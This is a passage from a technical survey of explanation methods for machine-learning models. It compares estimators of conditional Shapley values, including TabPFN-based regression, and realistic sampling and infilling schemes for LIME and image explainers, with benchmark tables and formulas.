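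Every output comes from a real row, so the model also never has to run on a composed input. Sampling only makes this requirement easier to meet, because even a good sampler occasionally produces a strange applicant, and the model's output for that applicant is included in the average.

However, a regression returns a single number, so users can't spot unrealistic replacements, such as a negative employment record, as they could with a sampler. The regressions also have to be fitted again for every new model, even if the data stay the same. Their form must suit the model too, since a straight line can't represent the loan model's threshold at ten years.

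Fitting a separate regression for each coalition again means $2^d-2$ models. A surrogate regression handles all coalitions at once by learning from masked rows. In the version that Olsen and colleagues devised, each training row appears once for every coalition. Zeros replace the absent values, and extra columns mark which values are missing, so that the regression can tell a real zero from a masked one. For applicant D and the coalition with only employment, the features in the order age, employment and income become

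$$(0,\ 30,\ 0\ \mid\ 1,\ 0,\ 1),$$

with D's full score of 80 as the answer to predict.

With 1,000 training rows, the table has 254,000 rows for eight features and more than 65 million for 16. Frye and colleagues' neural surrogate avoids building this table by choosing a random coalition for each row during training and replacing the absent features with −1, a value that never occurred in their data. But this single surrogate must learn a different relationship for every coalition from few examples of each.

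### Accuracy when the true values are known

Conditional Shapley values are known only for simulated data, so Aas and colleagues extended their simulation of three normally distributed features and a linear model to skewed data, data with two clusters, and a piecewise constant model. The Gaussian estimator was generally best for normal features. Weighting rows was best for clustered data, especially when the clusters were far apart. With skewed data and the piecewise constant model, the Gaussian and copula estimators did better once the skew was strong. All these methods beat independent draws on both skewed and clustered data.

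A harder test used ten skewed features with many extreme values and a boosted decision tree model. The results suggested combining two estimators.

| Estimator | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Independent draws (KernelSHAP) | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Weighted rows, $\sigma=0.1$ | 0.307 |
| Weighted rows for up to three kept features, Gaussian for more | 0.199 |

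The combination uses similar rows when there are enough of them and a formula when there aren't. It is less obvious why the Gaussian beat the copula, which should suit skewed columns better. Evidently the Gaussian estimator can get the model's average output roughly right without modeling each column's distribution accurately.

Aas and colleagues then applied the combination to a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of people's bank accounts. The new Shapley values closely matched KernelSHAP's for two features that were almost unrelated to the rest, but were very different for two that were strongly related to others. When they added up the values within groups of related features, the group that raised one customer's predicted risk the most under the new method lowered it the most under KernelSHAP. The true values are unknown, so the example shows how much the choice of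 estimator matters but not which explanation was right.

Olsen and colleagues compared all the approaches on eight normally distributed features. They varied the correlation between neighbouring features from 0 to 0.9, trained on 1,000 rows and explained 250 predictions.

Separate linear regressions were the most accurate when the model was linear and the features were correlated. They performed poorly when the model also included products of features, because they had the wrong form. Regressions that allowed curves did well on a model with curves but fell behind when the model also contained interactions. Projection pursuit was the best regression for models with both curves and interactions. It adds up smooth functions of weighted sums of the features, so it can represent interactions.

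The Gaussian and related estimators were the most accurate in most of the tests with correlated features, as expected, because the features were normally distributed. Trees and autoencoders usually ranked in the middle, and surrogate regressions were often among the least accurate.

With only 100 training rows, independent draws became more competitive because the other estimators had too little data to learn the dependence between features. With 5,000 or 20,000 rows, independent draws fell further behind. In all the tests, the same few inputs tended to have the largest errors whichever estimator Olsen and colleagues used. These inputs were often at the edges of the data, with few similar rows nearby, so an explanation for an unusual loan applicant is likely to be less reliable than one for a typical applicant.

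The methods also split their computation differently between training and explaining predictions. To explain 250 predictions from one of the models, the sampling methods that drew 250 replacements for each of the 254 coalitions had to run the model nearly 16 million times. The Gaussian estimator took about 37 minutes of processor time, while projection pursuit took half a second once its regressions had been trained. The gap is so large partly because the model was slow to run. A linear model completes the same number of runs in about three seconds.

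Olsen and colleagues recommend a parametric estimator for data whose distribution is nearly known. For other data they suggest a tree, an autoencoder or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. The regressions are a better choice for a lender that has to explain predictions for thousands of applicants, because they are trained only once.

### A score for real data

For real data, researchers need a score that doesn't require the true values. Frye and colleagues proposed checking how well each estimated coalition value predicts the model's full output. The version used in later comparisons, $\mathrm{MSE}_v$, averages the squared difference over all coalitions except the empty and the full one, and over $n$ test rows:

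$$\mathrm{MSE}_v=\frac{1}{2^d-2}\sum_{S}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(f(x^{i})-\hat v(S,x^{i})\Bigr)^2 .$$

This works because, by the variance formula for regression, the score on average equals the squared error of the estimated values plus the variance of the model's output when only the kept features are known. The variance is the same for every estimator, so a lower score means more accurate conditional values. Even a perfect estimator would have an $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ above zero, because employment alone can't determine the model's output for an applicant.

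Ratios of scores can therefore be misleading. In the drug-use survey, where Frye and colleagues could estimate the conditional distributions by counting, the best achievable score was 0.0436. Independent draws scored 0.0634, the autoencoder 0.0536 and the neural surrogate 0.0441. The score for independent draws is only 1.4 times the surrogate's, but subtracting the irreducible 0.0436 from both leaves errors of 0.0198 and 0.0005, a ratio of about 40.

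The surrogate also beat the autoencoder on the other three datasets in that study and needed about a tenth as many model runs. This conflicts with the weak results for surrogates in Olsen and colleagues' simulations. The two studies used different data, autoencoders and measures of error, so they don't settle which approach is better in general.

$\mathrm{MSE}_v$ measures only how accurate conditional values are, so a bad score doesn't count against independent draws for somebody who wants marginal values.

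### TabPFN as the regression

Until recently, fitting a separate neural network to every coalition was impractically slow. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, by Lars Olsen and Dennis Christensen, uses TabPFN, the network on which ExplainerPFN is based, to avoid this training. TabPFN's developers trained it on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It takes a new table with known answers as context and predicts the missing answers for other rows without changing its weights.

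For each coalition $S$, Olsen and Christensen give TabPFN the kept columns of the training data, with the outputs of the model under study as the targets. They also give it the kept columns of the rows to be explained, and its predictions for these rows are the estimates of $v(S)$. Only the choice of columns changes between coalitions. The model under study can be of any type.

Olsen and Christensen first tested the method on eight simulated features, with correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 between neighbours. The outcome was a weighted sum of the cosines of all eight features, plus random noise and two interactions, one between the first and second features and one between the third and fourth. Each interaction was a multiple of $ab(1+a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two features' values. They fitted the model under study, a smooth additive regression with the same interactions, to 1,000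 rows. Because the features were normally distributed, they could compute the true Shapley values for 250 test rows.

The parametric estimators were again the most accurate, helped by the normally distributed features. TabPFN was the best regression method. It beat the trees and autoencoders at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 and was close to them at 0.3. When Olsen and Christensen replaced the normal features with Burr-distributed ones, the parametric estimators became notably worse.

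By default, TabPFN averages eight predictions from slightly altered versions of the input. Using a single prediction was about as accurate here and reduced the total time from 210 to 64 seconds.

The real data came from four public sources. One of them, Abalone, appears in two versions, with and without a categorical feature. The table gives $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ for some of the methods. All the regressions are separate ones, and TabPFN is version 2 with eight predictions.

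| Estimator | Abalone, 7 features | Abalone, 8 features | Diabetes, 10 | Wine, 11 | Adult, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 8.679 | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | – | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Autoencoder (VAEAC) | 1.182 | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Projection pursuit regression | 1.169 | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Random forest regression | 1.239 | 1.259 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
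| TabPFN regression | 1.135 | 1.145 | 0.125 | 0.144 | 0.029 |

On Abalone with seven continuous features, independent draws scored 8.679 and TabPFN scored 1.135, the best result of any method. The first score is 7.6 times the second, but both contain the same irreducible part, so the ratio of the errors in the coalition values must be larger. If that part were 1, for example, the remaining errors would be 7.679 and 0.135, a ratio of 57. The true size of the irreducible part is unknown, but it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, so the difference of about 7.5 is also the difference between the errors in the coalition values.

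Most of this improvement comes from modelling the dependence at all. The seven measurements have an average correlation of 0.89, and every estimator in the table that takes this into account scores below 1.4. TabPFN scores only slightly better than projection pursuit, which took just over two minutes on an ordinary processor. Olsen and Christensen report that, with the eighth feature included, TabPFN's score was 3.3 per cent lower than the previous best, from the autoencoder, and that it took four minutes instead of about 12 hours. Projection pursuit had almost the same score as the autoencoder but took less than four minutes.

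TabPFN's lead was even smaller on the diabetes data, where it scored 0.125 in 12 minutes and separate linear regressions scored 0.126 in two seconds. The model being explained was linear, so this fits the advice to choose a regression of the same form as the model.

### Where TabPFN falls short

TabPFN did worse when the model under study was made of decision trees. The output of such a model jumps at each split, and a random forest can reproduce these jumps better than TabPFN. The paper describes TabPFN as only marginally worse than the best method in these cases. That is fair for Adult, the census data, where TabPFN scored 0.029 and the random forest 0.027, but not for Wine, where the random forest scored 0.071 and TabPFN scored 0.144, practically the same as independent draws. Another version of TabPFN, trained partly on real tables, reached only 0.129. TabPFN took less than half an hour,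 compared with more than nine hours for the random forest, but its estimate on these data was poor.

TabPFN was also less accurate as a single surrogate for all coalitions. The simplest approach gave TabPFN the complete training table once and marked the absent features of each new row as missing. With this approach and eight predictions, version 2.5 scored about 0.45 on the diabetes data, more than twice the score for independent draws. Olsen and Christensen suggest that TabPFN's synthetic training tables contained too few cases with whole columns missing.

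Adding masked rows to the context helped, but TabPFN 2.5 accepts only 50,000 rows by default, which leaves about 197 examples of each coalition for eight features and three for 14. Using a separate context for each coalition size gave more examples and better results, and on Abalone this variant beat every method that did not use TabPFN. It was still less accurate than separate regressions with TabPFN and took about an hour instead of two minutes.

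### The cost of many coalitions

TabPFN does not need training for each coalition, but each coalition still needs its own pass through the network. The census data have 14 features, which give $2^{14}=16{,}384$ coalitions, and each pass uses 30,000 training rows as context. Explaining the predictions for 162 people took about three days on a GPU. Olsen and Christensen compare this with 35 days for tree-based regression, although the two figures come from different hardware.

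Averaging eight predictions took up much of the three days. With a single prediction, version 2.5 took under 11 hours and had the same score to three decimal places. That is still slow for a table of this size, and each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions. With 20 features there would be 64 times as many, and the run would take about a month if the time per coalition stayed the same.

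KernelSHAP's usual remedy is to query only a sample of coalitions, for example 2,000. It can be used with any of the estimators, but Olsen and colleagues warn that the result is likely to be poor when the sample is a tiny fraction of the total. Their comparisons, like those with TabPFN, use every coalition, so the published errors don't include the error from sampling coalitions.

Another remedy is to explain groups of related features, keeping or removing each group as a whole. Using the 12 groups that Aas and colleagues identified among the 28 bank-account features would reduce the number of coalitions from 268 million to 4,096. The explanation would then give no credit to individual features within a group.

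Much faster explanations are already possible for marginal Shapley values. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) presents a network similar to TabPFN that returns a prediction and its Shapley values in the same pass. On 14 datasets with few features, it averaged 0.06 seconds, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP, and the two sets of values agreed closely. But the network explains only its own predictions, and during training the values for absent features came from randomly chosen rows, so its explanations ignore the dependence between kept and absent features.

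Olsen and Christensen propose estimating conditional values with a tabular network trained on data with whole columns missing. A single network might be as accurate for every coalition as the separate regressions are.

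## Realistic neighbourhoods for local surrogate models

SHAP averages the model's outputs over the completed applicants, so it doesn't matter how closely they resemble the original applicant. LIME fits a line that only has to hold near the original applicant, so it needs complete applicants who are close to the original. They must also differ from the original in enough ways for a regression to separate the features' effects. If they must be realistic as well, these requirements conflict.

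### Near, varied and realistic

Standard LIME does poorly at keeping its samples close to the point being explained. The samples spread as widely as the training data, and LIME only gives more weight to the nearby ones. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, show the effect on two interlocking crescents of points from different classes. LIME's lines for three of the points had similar slopes, although the decision boundary of the random forest being explained ran in a different direction near each one.

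Their alternative finds the nearest input that the classifier labels differently and samples evenly from a small ball around it. They then scored each surrogate on how well it reproduced the classifier's decisions at random points in a ball around the original input. On credit data, where a perfect score is 1, the average was 0.67 for LIME, 0.70 for LIME with narrower weights and 0.85 for the new method. But both balls can contain combinations of values that no real person could have, so a method can score well even if its samples include them.

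Narrowing the weights can also shrink the fitted slopes, because LIME usually fits a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. The 2023 paper *GLIME* traces much of LIME's instability to tiny sample weights, which let this penalty dominate the fit. Suppose a table has ten independent columns and a sample $D$ standard deviations away gets the weight $\exp(-2D^2)$. The average weight is then 1/3,125, so 5,000 samples carry the same total weight as 1.6 full-weight samples. With a ridge penalty of 1, the fitted slopes would be about a quarter of their true size.

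Realistic samples create a different problem, which is easiest to see on a curve. Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020), in *MeLIME*, generated 10,000 points on a spiral,

$$x_1=\theta\cos\theta+\text{noise},\qquad x_2=\theta\sin\theta+\text{noise},$$

and trained a neural network to predict the length of the spiral up to each point. They explained the prediction at (0, 8), the top of one of the turns. The curve is almost horizontal there, and moving left along it makes the spiral longer, so $x_1$ should get most of the credit.

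LIME ranked $x_2$ as the most important feature. Many of its Gaussian samples fell between the turns of the spiral, where length is undefined and the network had no training data. Points higher up are on a later turn, where the length is greater, so a network that interpolates between turns will probably make $x_2$ look important.

Sampling exactly on the curve avoids those empty areas but leaves the coefficients undetermined. Near (0, 8), one more unit of length changes $x_1$ by −0.992 and $x_2$ by 0.126. A surrogate with slopes $b_1$ and $b_2$ therefore fits the nearby points whenever

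$$-0.992\,b_1+0.126\,b_2=1 .$$

The slopes (−1.01, 0), which give all the credit to $x_1$, satisfy this equation, and so do (0, 7.9), which give it all to $x_2$. More samples don't help, because they all vary in the same direction. A longer stretch of the spiral would bend enough to separate the two features, but a linear surrogate would no longer fit it.

The loan data have the same problem. Age and years of employment have a correlation of 0.998 in the background rows, so realistic neighbours who are older have nearly always worked longer. A regression on such neighbours can hardly separate the effects of the two features on the score.

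### Kernels and autoencoders

For the spiral, MeLIME takes the training points within a chosen radius of the input, picks one at random and adds a little Gaussian noise. This samples from a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on every data point. A variant called GMM-LIME uses a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data with fewer, larger bumps.

MeLIME correctly assigned most of the importance to $x_1$. It could do so because noise in both the data and the samples moves points slightly off the curve, which makes it possible to determine the coefficients. The network was trained on points in this narrow band, so its outputs there are more reliable than those between the turns.

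With many features, few or no training rows may fall within the radius. Botari and colleagues therefore offer a version that first compresses the data to a few dimensions. Another version uses a variational autoencoder to encode the input, shifts each number in the encoding by a random amount up to a set limit, and decodes the result. MeLIME draws samples in batches until the coefficients stop changing by more than a set amount, which should make repeated runs agree better.

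Botari and colleagues also explained how a random forest classified one iris flower from the size of its petals and sepals. The surrogate's prediction differed from the forest's by about 0.12 with LIME and at most 0.04 with MeLIME. They had expected the petals to matter most, and MeLIME's explanation matched that expectation. However, they also found LIME's explanation broadly reasonable, and the comparison covers only one flower.

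*ALIME* (Shankaranarayana and Runje, 2019), an earlier method, uses an autoencoder only to weight the samples. It trains the autoencoder to remove noise from training rows, draws a large pool of Gaussian samples and encodes all of them. To explain an input, it keeps the samples whose codes are most similar to the input's, weights them by that similarity and fits a ridge regression.

The samples are as unrealistic as LIME's, and the new weights can be higher for impossible samples than for plausible ones. For example, a linear autoencoder might compress standardised age and years of employment into one number, effectively their sum. The 31-year-old with 32 years of employment from earlier is one standard deviation below the applicant in age and one above in employment. These differences cancel, so this person gets the same code as the applicant and full weight. A plausible 31-year-old with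 eight years of employment gets less weight. An autoencoder that removes noise has a similar tendency, because it is trained to ignore departures from the data.

Shankaranarayana and Runje tested ALIME on three medical datasets with 155 to 699 patients. Its surrogates fitted their samples better than LIME's, and its coefficients varied less over ten runs. But they measured each method's fit on its own samples, and ALIME kept only the samples closest to the input being explained, which are easier to fit with a linear model. ALIME also matched the network's predictions better at the explained inputs, although a surrogate can match the prediction at one point and still have the wrong slopes.

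Other researchers changed the surrogate. Ranjbar and Safabakhsh (2022), in *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME*, kept ALIME's weights but fitted a decision tree, and reported better stability and fidelity. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Improving Local Fidelity Through Sampling and Modeling Nonlinearity*, use regression splines, which join several straight pieces. A flexible surrogate can follow the model over a wider neighbourhood, so the samples can vary more, but it still can't separate the effects of features that always change together.

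### Moving at right angles to the data

MeLIME is designed to stay close to the data. *EMaP* (Vu, Mai and Thai, 2025) estimates the directions in which the data vary around a point, then perturbs the point only at right angles to them.

Their first argument concerns the same ambiguity as the spiral. Suppose the data lie on a curve and a classifier's straight decision boundary crosses it. Samples on the curve show only where the boundary crosses, while samples on both sides of the curve can also show the angle.

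The second argument is topological, which means it concerns properties such as how many separate pieces or holes a shape has. Vu and colleagues use C-shaped data and a model whose output rises from 0 at one end of the C to 1 at the other. Moving points along the C can push some of them into the gap between its ends, where outputs near 0 and near 1 meet. Moving points at right angles to the C is less likely to close the gap, so the model's output fluctuates less.

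To make this precise, Vu and colleagues measure how much a perturbation changes the distances between data points. If every point moves by the same small amount, the distortion is

$$d_J=\tfrac12\max_{i,j}\bigl|d(x_i,x_j)-d(\tilde x_i,\tilde x_j)\bigr|,$$

where $\tilde x_i$ is the new position of point $x_i$ and $d$ is the distance. Take two points that are 1 apart and move each by 0.1. If they move towards each other, the distance falls to 0.8 and the distortion is 0.1. If they move at right angles to the line between them, in opposite directions, the distance becomes $\sqrt{1^2+0.2^2}\approx1.02$ and the distortion is about 0.01.

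Vu and colleagues prove that, for data in a flat subspace and small enough perturbations, no perturbation at right angles to the subspace distorts the data more than the worst perturbation within it. This is only a worst-case result, since some moves within the subspace cause no distortion, as when two points shift together along a line. They therefore also counted connected pieces and loops at different scales, before and after perturbation, in three tabular datasets and two image datasets. Perturbations at right angles preserved these features better on average at every noise level.

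Perturbations can preserve the shape of the data and still produce unrealistic inputs. If two columns are always equal, a move at right angles to the data raises one and lowers the other, so the two no longer match. EMaP's samples stay close to real data only because its moves are tiny (0.001 for text and 0.0001 for images, with all features scaled between 0 and 1).

These moves also follow the directions in which the data constrain the model least. When the two columns are equal, the model $f=x_1+c\,(x_1-x_2)$ gives the same outputs for every $c$. But if $x_1$ rises by $t$ and $x_2$ falls by $t$, the output changes by $(1+2c)\,t$. EMaP's explanation therefore depends on $c$, even if $c$ is an accident of training, so the off-manifold problem remains.

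EMaP works in three steps.

1. A program called UMAP learns a map of the training data with only a few dimensions.
2. EMaP chooses starting points, called pivots, which are the input and several training examples from each class. It estimates a flat subspace around each pivot.
3. It adds random noise to each pivot and subtracts the part of the noise that lies within the subspace. LIME then weights the resulting samples by their distance from the input on the low-dimensional map.

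The extra pivots are necessary because if all the samples started from the input, they would vary only at right angles to the data, and the regression could not estimate the effect of moving along the data. But pivots from every class can be far from the input, so EMaP gains variety in its samples at the expense of some closeness.

Vu and colleagues first tested EMaP on four collections of product reviews. The classifier was a logistic regression that used only some of the 1,000 features, so they knew which features the explanations should identify. EMaP recovered these features more reliably than LIME did. This is good evidence because it compares the explanations with the model itself. But the benefit probably doesn't come from more realistic samples, since a logistic regression can't behave erratically on strange texts.

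Vu and colleagues tested EMaP on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). In the first test, they added noise to all but the 40 or 80 most important pixels and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. EMaP did well on both datasets, though the test may favour it because the noise is much like EMaP's own samples. The second test compared the explanation with the model's response to perturbations, and EMaP scored best among the methods that don't look inside the network. The third test erased the top 20 per cent of pixels, and EMaP clearly beat LIME only on clothing.

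It is also unclear how much EMaP gains from adding noise at right angles to its subspace. A digit has 784 pixels and the subspace has two or three dimensions, so subtracting the noise within the subspace removes less than half a per cent of the noise's variance on average. The samples are almost the same as pivots with ordinary Gaussian noise added, so the better scores probably come more from the pivots and the new distances than from the direction of the noise.

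Learning the map took about four minutes for 60,000 images. Each explanation then took about 1.3 to 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for LIME.

### More realistic images

LIME's grey patches rarely occur in photographs, but blur, noise and low contrast do. Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, applied these distortions to patches of an image instead of blanking the patches out. They also tried weighting the samples with MS-SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look to people.

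In a preliminary test on the two crescents, Kleinlein and colleagues made evenly spread samples gradually more like the real data, and the surrogates became more like one fitted to real data. That is almost bound to happen, as they partly concede, and it doesn't show which surrogate describes the classifier better.

Their main test used 25 images and blurred, noisy and altered-contrast versions of each. They measured how much the explanation of a distorted image differed from that of the clean one. The average difference was always smaller with MS-SSIM weights than with LIME's usual weights. Distorting the patches with the same kind of distortion as the image also gave equal or smaller differences, but only with the usual weights.

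An explanation can be stable without being faithful to the model. A method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect stability score. The score also improves if all the coefficients shrink, which can happen when a new weighting gives most samples very small weights.

Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, go further and generate whole new images. They judge a sampler by three criteria:

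- distribution alignment, which requires that samples of a real image follow the distribution of real images;
- diversity, which requires samples that explore different classes and directions;
- locality, which requires samples close to the original.

Returning the original image every time would satisfy the first and third criteria and fail the second completely. Larger changes increase diversity but reduce locality.

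POMELO's first sampler uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that converts an image into a code of random-looking numbers and can convert the code back exactly. The sampler moves the code towards a random one, by half the distance on average, and decodes the result. The second sampler uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. This sampler adds noise to the original image in 50 predictable steps, then removes it in 50 slightly random ones, so the result differs from the original.

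Every part of the image can change, so LIME's record of kept and removed patches no longer works. POMELO gives each patch $s_i$ a score between 0 and 1,

$$r_i=1-\frac{\lVert x[s_i]-\tilde x[s_i]\rVert_1}{\text{largest possible change}},$$

where the numerator adds up the differences between the pixels of the original and the sample. A linear surrogate then predicts the classifier's output from these scores. The scores show how much a patch changed but not how, so blond hair that turns brown can get the same score as blond hair that turns grey.

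Ademi and colleagues trained a network to recognise hair colour in small portraits of celebrities. It classified 91 per cent of validation images correctly. They measured distribution alignment by calculating how far the internal features of each image were from those typical of the training data, so lower scores mean more typical images.

| Images | Score |
|---|---|
| Flow samples | 398 |
| Real portraits not used in training | 413 |
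| Diffusion samples | 415 |
| Patches filled by a diffusion model | 418 |
| Patches replaced with their average colour | 423 |
| Blurred patches | 496 |
| Grey patches | 611 |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 640 |
| Black patches | 717 |
| Random noise | 1,388 |

Images from both generators scored about as well as real portraits, while images with blacked-out patches looked less like portraits than pictures of animals and vehicles did. But filling patches with their average colour, a common choice in LIME, scored only ten points worse than real portraits, so by this measure a user could avoid most of the problem without a generator. Average colours did well on only one of diversity and locality, while the generators balanced the two better.

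The black patches also showed that a replacement can bias an explanation. They pushed the classifier's predictions towards black hair, so LIME was partly measuring the effect of painting parts of the image black.

Ademi and colleagues chose the samplers' settings by looking at the resulting images. Moving halfway towards a random face is a large change for a local explanation. The generators also need the training data or similar data. For 1,000 samples, the flow took about 5 seconds and the diffusion model 35, compared with 2 for LIME's usual replacements. Explanations based on average colours were about ten times as stable over repeated runs as those based on generated images.

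### Better by which measure?

People had marked the hair in the portraits, and POMELO's explanations, especially those from the flow, overlapped with the marked areas more than LIME's did. This suggests that POMELO's explanations look sensible, but not that they describe the classifier correctly. If the classifier relied on the background, a correct explanation would highlight the background and overlap little with the hair.

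Ademi and colleagues also tested fidelity by removing the most important pixels first and recording how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. The result depended on what replaced the removed pixels, and each explanation generally did best when the replacement was the same kind its sampler used. For example, explanations based on black patches did well when the removed pixels turned black. Ademi and colleagues therefore drew no firm conclusion from the test.

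The term "local" has no agreed meaning. In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) compared the neighbourhoods that several methods generate for the same prediction and found that they covered very different areas. LEAP, for example, samples within the subspace in which the data vary locally, whereas EMaP removes exactly those directions. Poyiadzi and colleagues conclude that the resulting explanations are generally not comparable, because the methods lack a definition of what the user should learn from the explanation.

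Knab and colleagues point out that a low error can also come from a neighbourhood that is easy to fit, and a high one from a surrogate that is too simple. To compare samplers fairly, researchers would have to fit the same type of surrogate to samples from each and test all the surrogates on the same new inputs. Testing on real neighbours would measure something different from testing on random points in a ball.

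### The model or the generator?

A realistic sampler doesn't always change what the surrogate measures. Suppose a linear model adds 10 points for each standard deviation of employment and ignores age. An unpenalized linear regression on both features recovers the coefficients 10 and 0 from any samples in which employment and age aren't perfectly correlated. Correlation makes the estimates less precise only if the surrogate can't match the model exactly, as when the model is curved.

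However, LIME often limits the number of features or penalises large coefficients. If the surrogate includes age but leaves out employment, the coefficient of age is 10 times the correlation between the two in the samples. This is 0 if the features are sampled independently and 9.98 if the samples keep the correlation in the background rows. With correlated samples, a strong ridge penalty would instead split the credit almost equally between the two features. In both cases, age gets credit because of how the samples are drawn, as it does with conditional Shapley values.

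The same can happen with generated images. Ademi and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every blond celebrity has blue eyes. The generator would change hair and eyes together, and POMELO would highlight both, even if the classifier used only the hair. They say POMELO explains the model and the data distribution together, and recommend it for finding misleading correlations in the data. To find out whether the classifier uses the eyes, a user would need portraits in which only the eyes change, and a generator that has learned this correlation would rarely produce them.

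## Filling in removed parts of images and text

POMELO's generators redraw the whole portrait, but a generator can also redraw only the part that the explainer removes. Every sample then still corresponds to a coalition, so occlusion, LIME and SHAP can use it without any other change. The new content, called infill, replaces the grey patches and deleted words that these methods normally use.

### Why grey patches, blur and blanks aren't neutral

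When part of an input is replaced, a classifier reacts to the new content as well as to the loss of the original. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, point out that black can represent an empty background in pictures of handwritten digits, but no colour does this in photographs. A grey pixel in a photograph, for example, means that something is grey.

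In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) ran LIME on 200 photographs with 500 samples each. For about a fifth of these samples, the classifier's top label was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a kind of mushroom. In a photograph of a freight car, a grey patch over part of the car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out the background lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still visible.

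Blurring has the opposite problem, because it leaves too much of the object in the image. Agarwal and Nguyen cut 1,000 birds out of photographs, filled the holes using four methods, and counted how often a classifier still gave the right label.

| Filling | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Infill from a generator | 8.9% |
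| Random noise | 4.4% |

The bird's outline remains visible in the blurred and grey versions. Noise hides the bird from the classifier even better than infill does, but only infill produces an image that looks like a photograph. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire photographs, the classifier still gave the original class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess.

In text, deleting words leaves fragments such as "movie bad". This is especially unhelpful for a classifier that judges grammar, because removing almost any word can make a sentence ungrammatical. Replacing words with blanks at least keeps the other words in their places. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, replace words with underscores to find which parts of a prompt lead a language model to produce, for example, toxic text.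 They note that underscores, unlike deletion, show the model that something was there.

### Prediction difference analysis

In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko defined a feature's importance as the change in the prediction when the feature's value is unknown. They averaged the model's output over the feature's possible values, but drew these values independently of the other features. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues adapted this method, called prediction difference analysis, to images in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017). They made the draws depend on the surrounding pixels. Their version works in five steps.

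1. Select a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and the square of 14 by 14 pixels around it.
2. Draw ten new versions of the patch from a multivariate normal distribution, given the other pixels in the square.
3. Run the classifier on the ten resulting images and average the probabilities of the class $c$. The average is an estimate of $p(c\mid x_{\setminus w})$, the prediction for the image $x$ when the patch $w$ is unknown.
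4. Calculate the weight of evidence,
$$\mathrm{WE}_w=\log_2\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)}-\log_2\frac{p(c\mid x_{\setminus w})}{1-p(c\mid x_{\setminus w})}.$$
5. Repeat this for every position, and give each pixel the average over all the patches that contain it.

A negative weight means the classifier becomes more confident in the class without the patch. Zintgraf and colleagues also tried replacing the patch with one copied from the same position in other photographs, a method that ignores the surroundings. Sampling patches conditioned on the surroundings concentrated the credit more closely on the object, but they judged this by looking at the maps, without a known correct answer to compare them with.

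With conditional draws, a patch gets a high weight only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues consider this an advantage because it gives redundant pixels less weight. But the better a generator can guess the removed part, the less important that part appears. This restoration problem affects every method in this section that fills gaps from context.

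Sampling from a normal distribution is a poor way to fill in removed parts of an image. In an example from Yi and colleagues, a classifier gave a photograph of a ptarmigan, a type of grouse, a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the bird with normal draws lowered the probability to 0.19, while replacing part of the background lowered it to 0.16. The weight of evidence would be about 1.7 for the bird and 2.0 for the background. The draws looked so unlike a photograph that they lowered the probability wherever they were placed.

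Yi and colleagues instead trained a neural network, PatchSampler, on the classifier's training data to sample 8-by-8-pixel patches based on the surrounding 24-by-24-pixel area. Replacing the background with these samples hardly changed the prediction, and the map highlighted the bird.

The method is also slow, taking Zintgraf and colleagues 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the classifier. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) criticizes the method for using only a small surrounding square, since the rest of the scene can change what a patch is likely to contain.

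### Inpainting networks

An inpainting network fills a hole of any shape using the whole visible image. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used such networks to search for the smallest set of pixels that supports a prediction. Their method, FIDO, gives each pixel a probability $\theta$ of being kept and draws a binary mask $z$ from these probabilities, with 1 for a kept pixel. The image that the classifier receives is

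$$\phi(x,z)=z\odot x+(1-z)\odot\hat x,$$

where $\hat x$ is the infill and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. FIDO adjusts the probabilities to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[-s(\phi(x,z))+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\bigr].$$

The score $s$ is the log odds of the class, $\lVert z\rVert_1$ counts the kept pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each kept pixel. The final probabilities are the explanation. A search takes about a minute per image on a GPU.

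Chang and colleagues compared six ways to fill in removed parts of an image: average colour, blur, random colours, the average of nearby pixels, an autoencoder and an inpainting network called CA-GAN. For each, they measured the share of the highlighted area that lay outside the box annotators had drawn around the object. CA-GAN had the smallest share across 1,971 photographs, but this does not necessarily make its maps the most faithful to the classifier.

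Yi and colleagues object that CA-GAN always fills a given hole in the same way, but averaging over an unknown patch requires many possible fillings.

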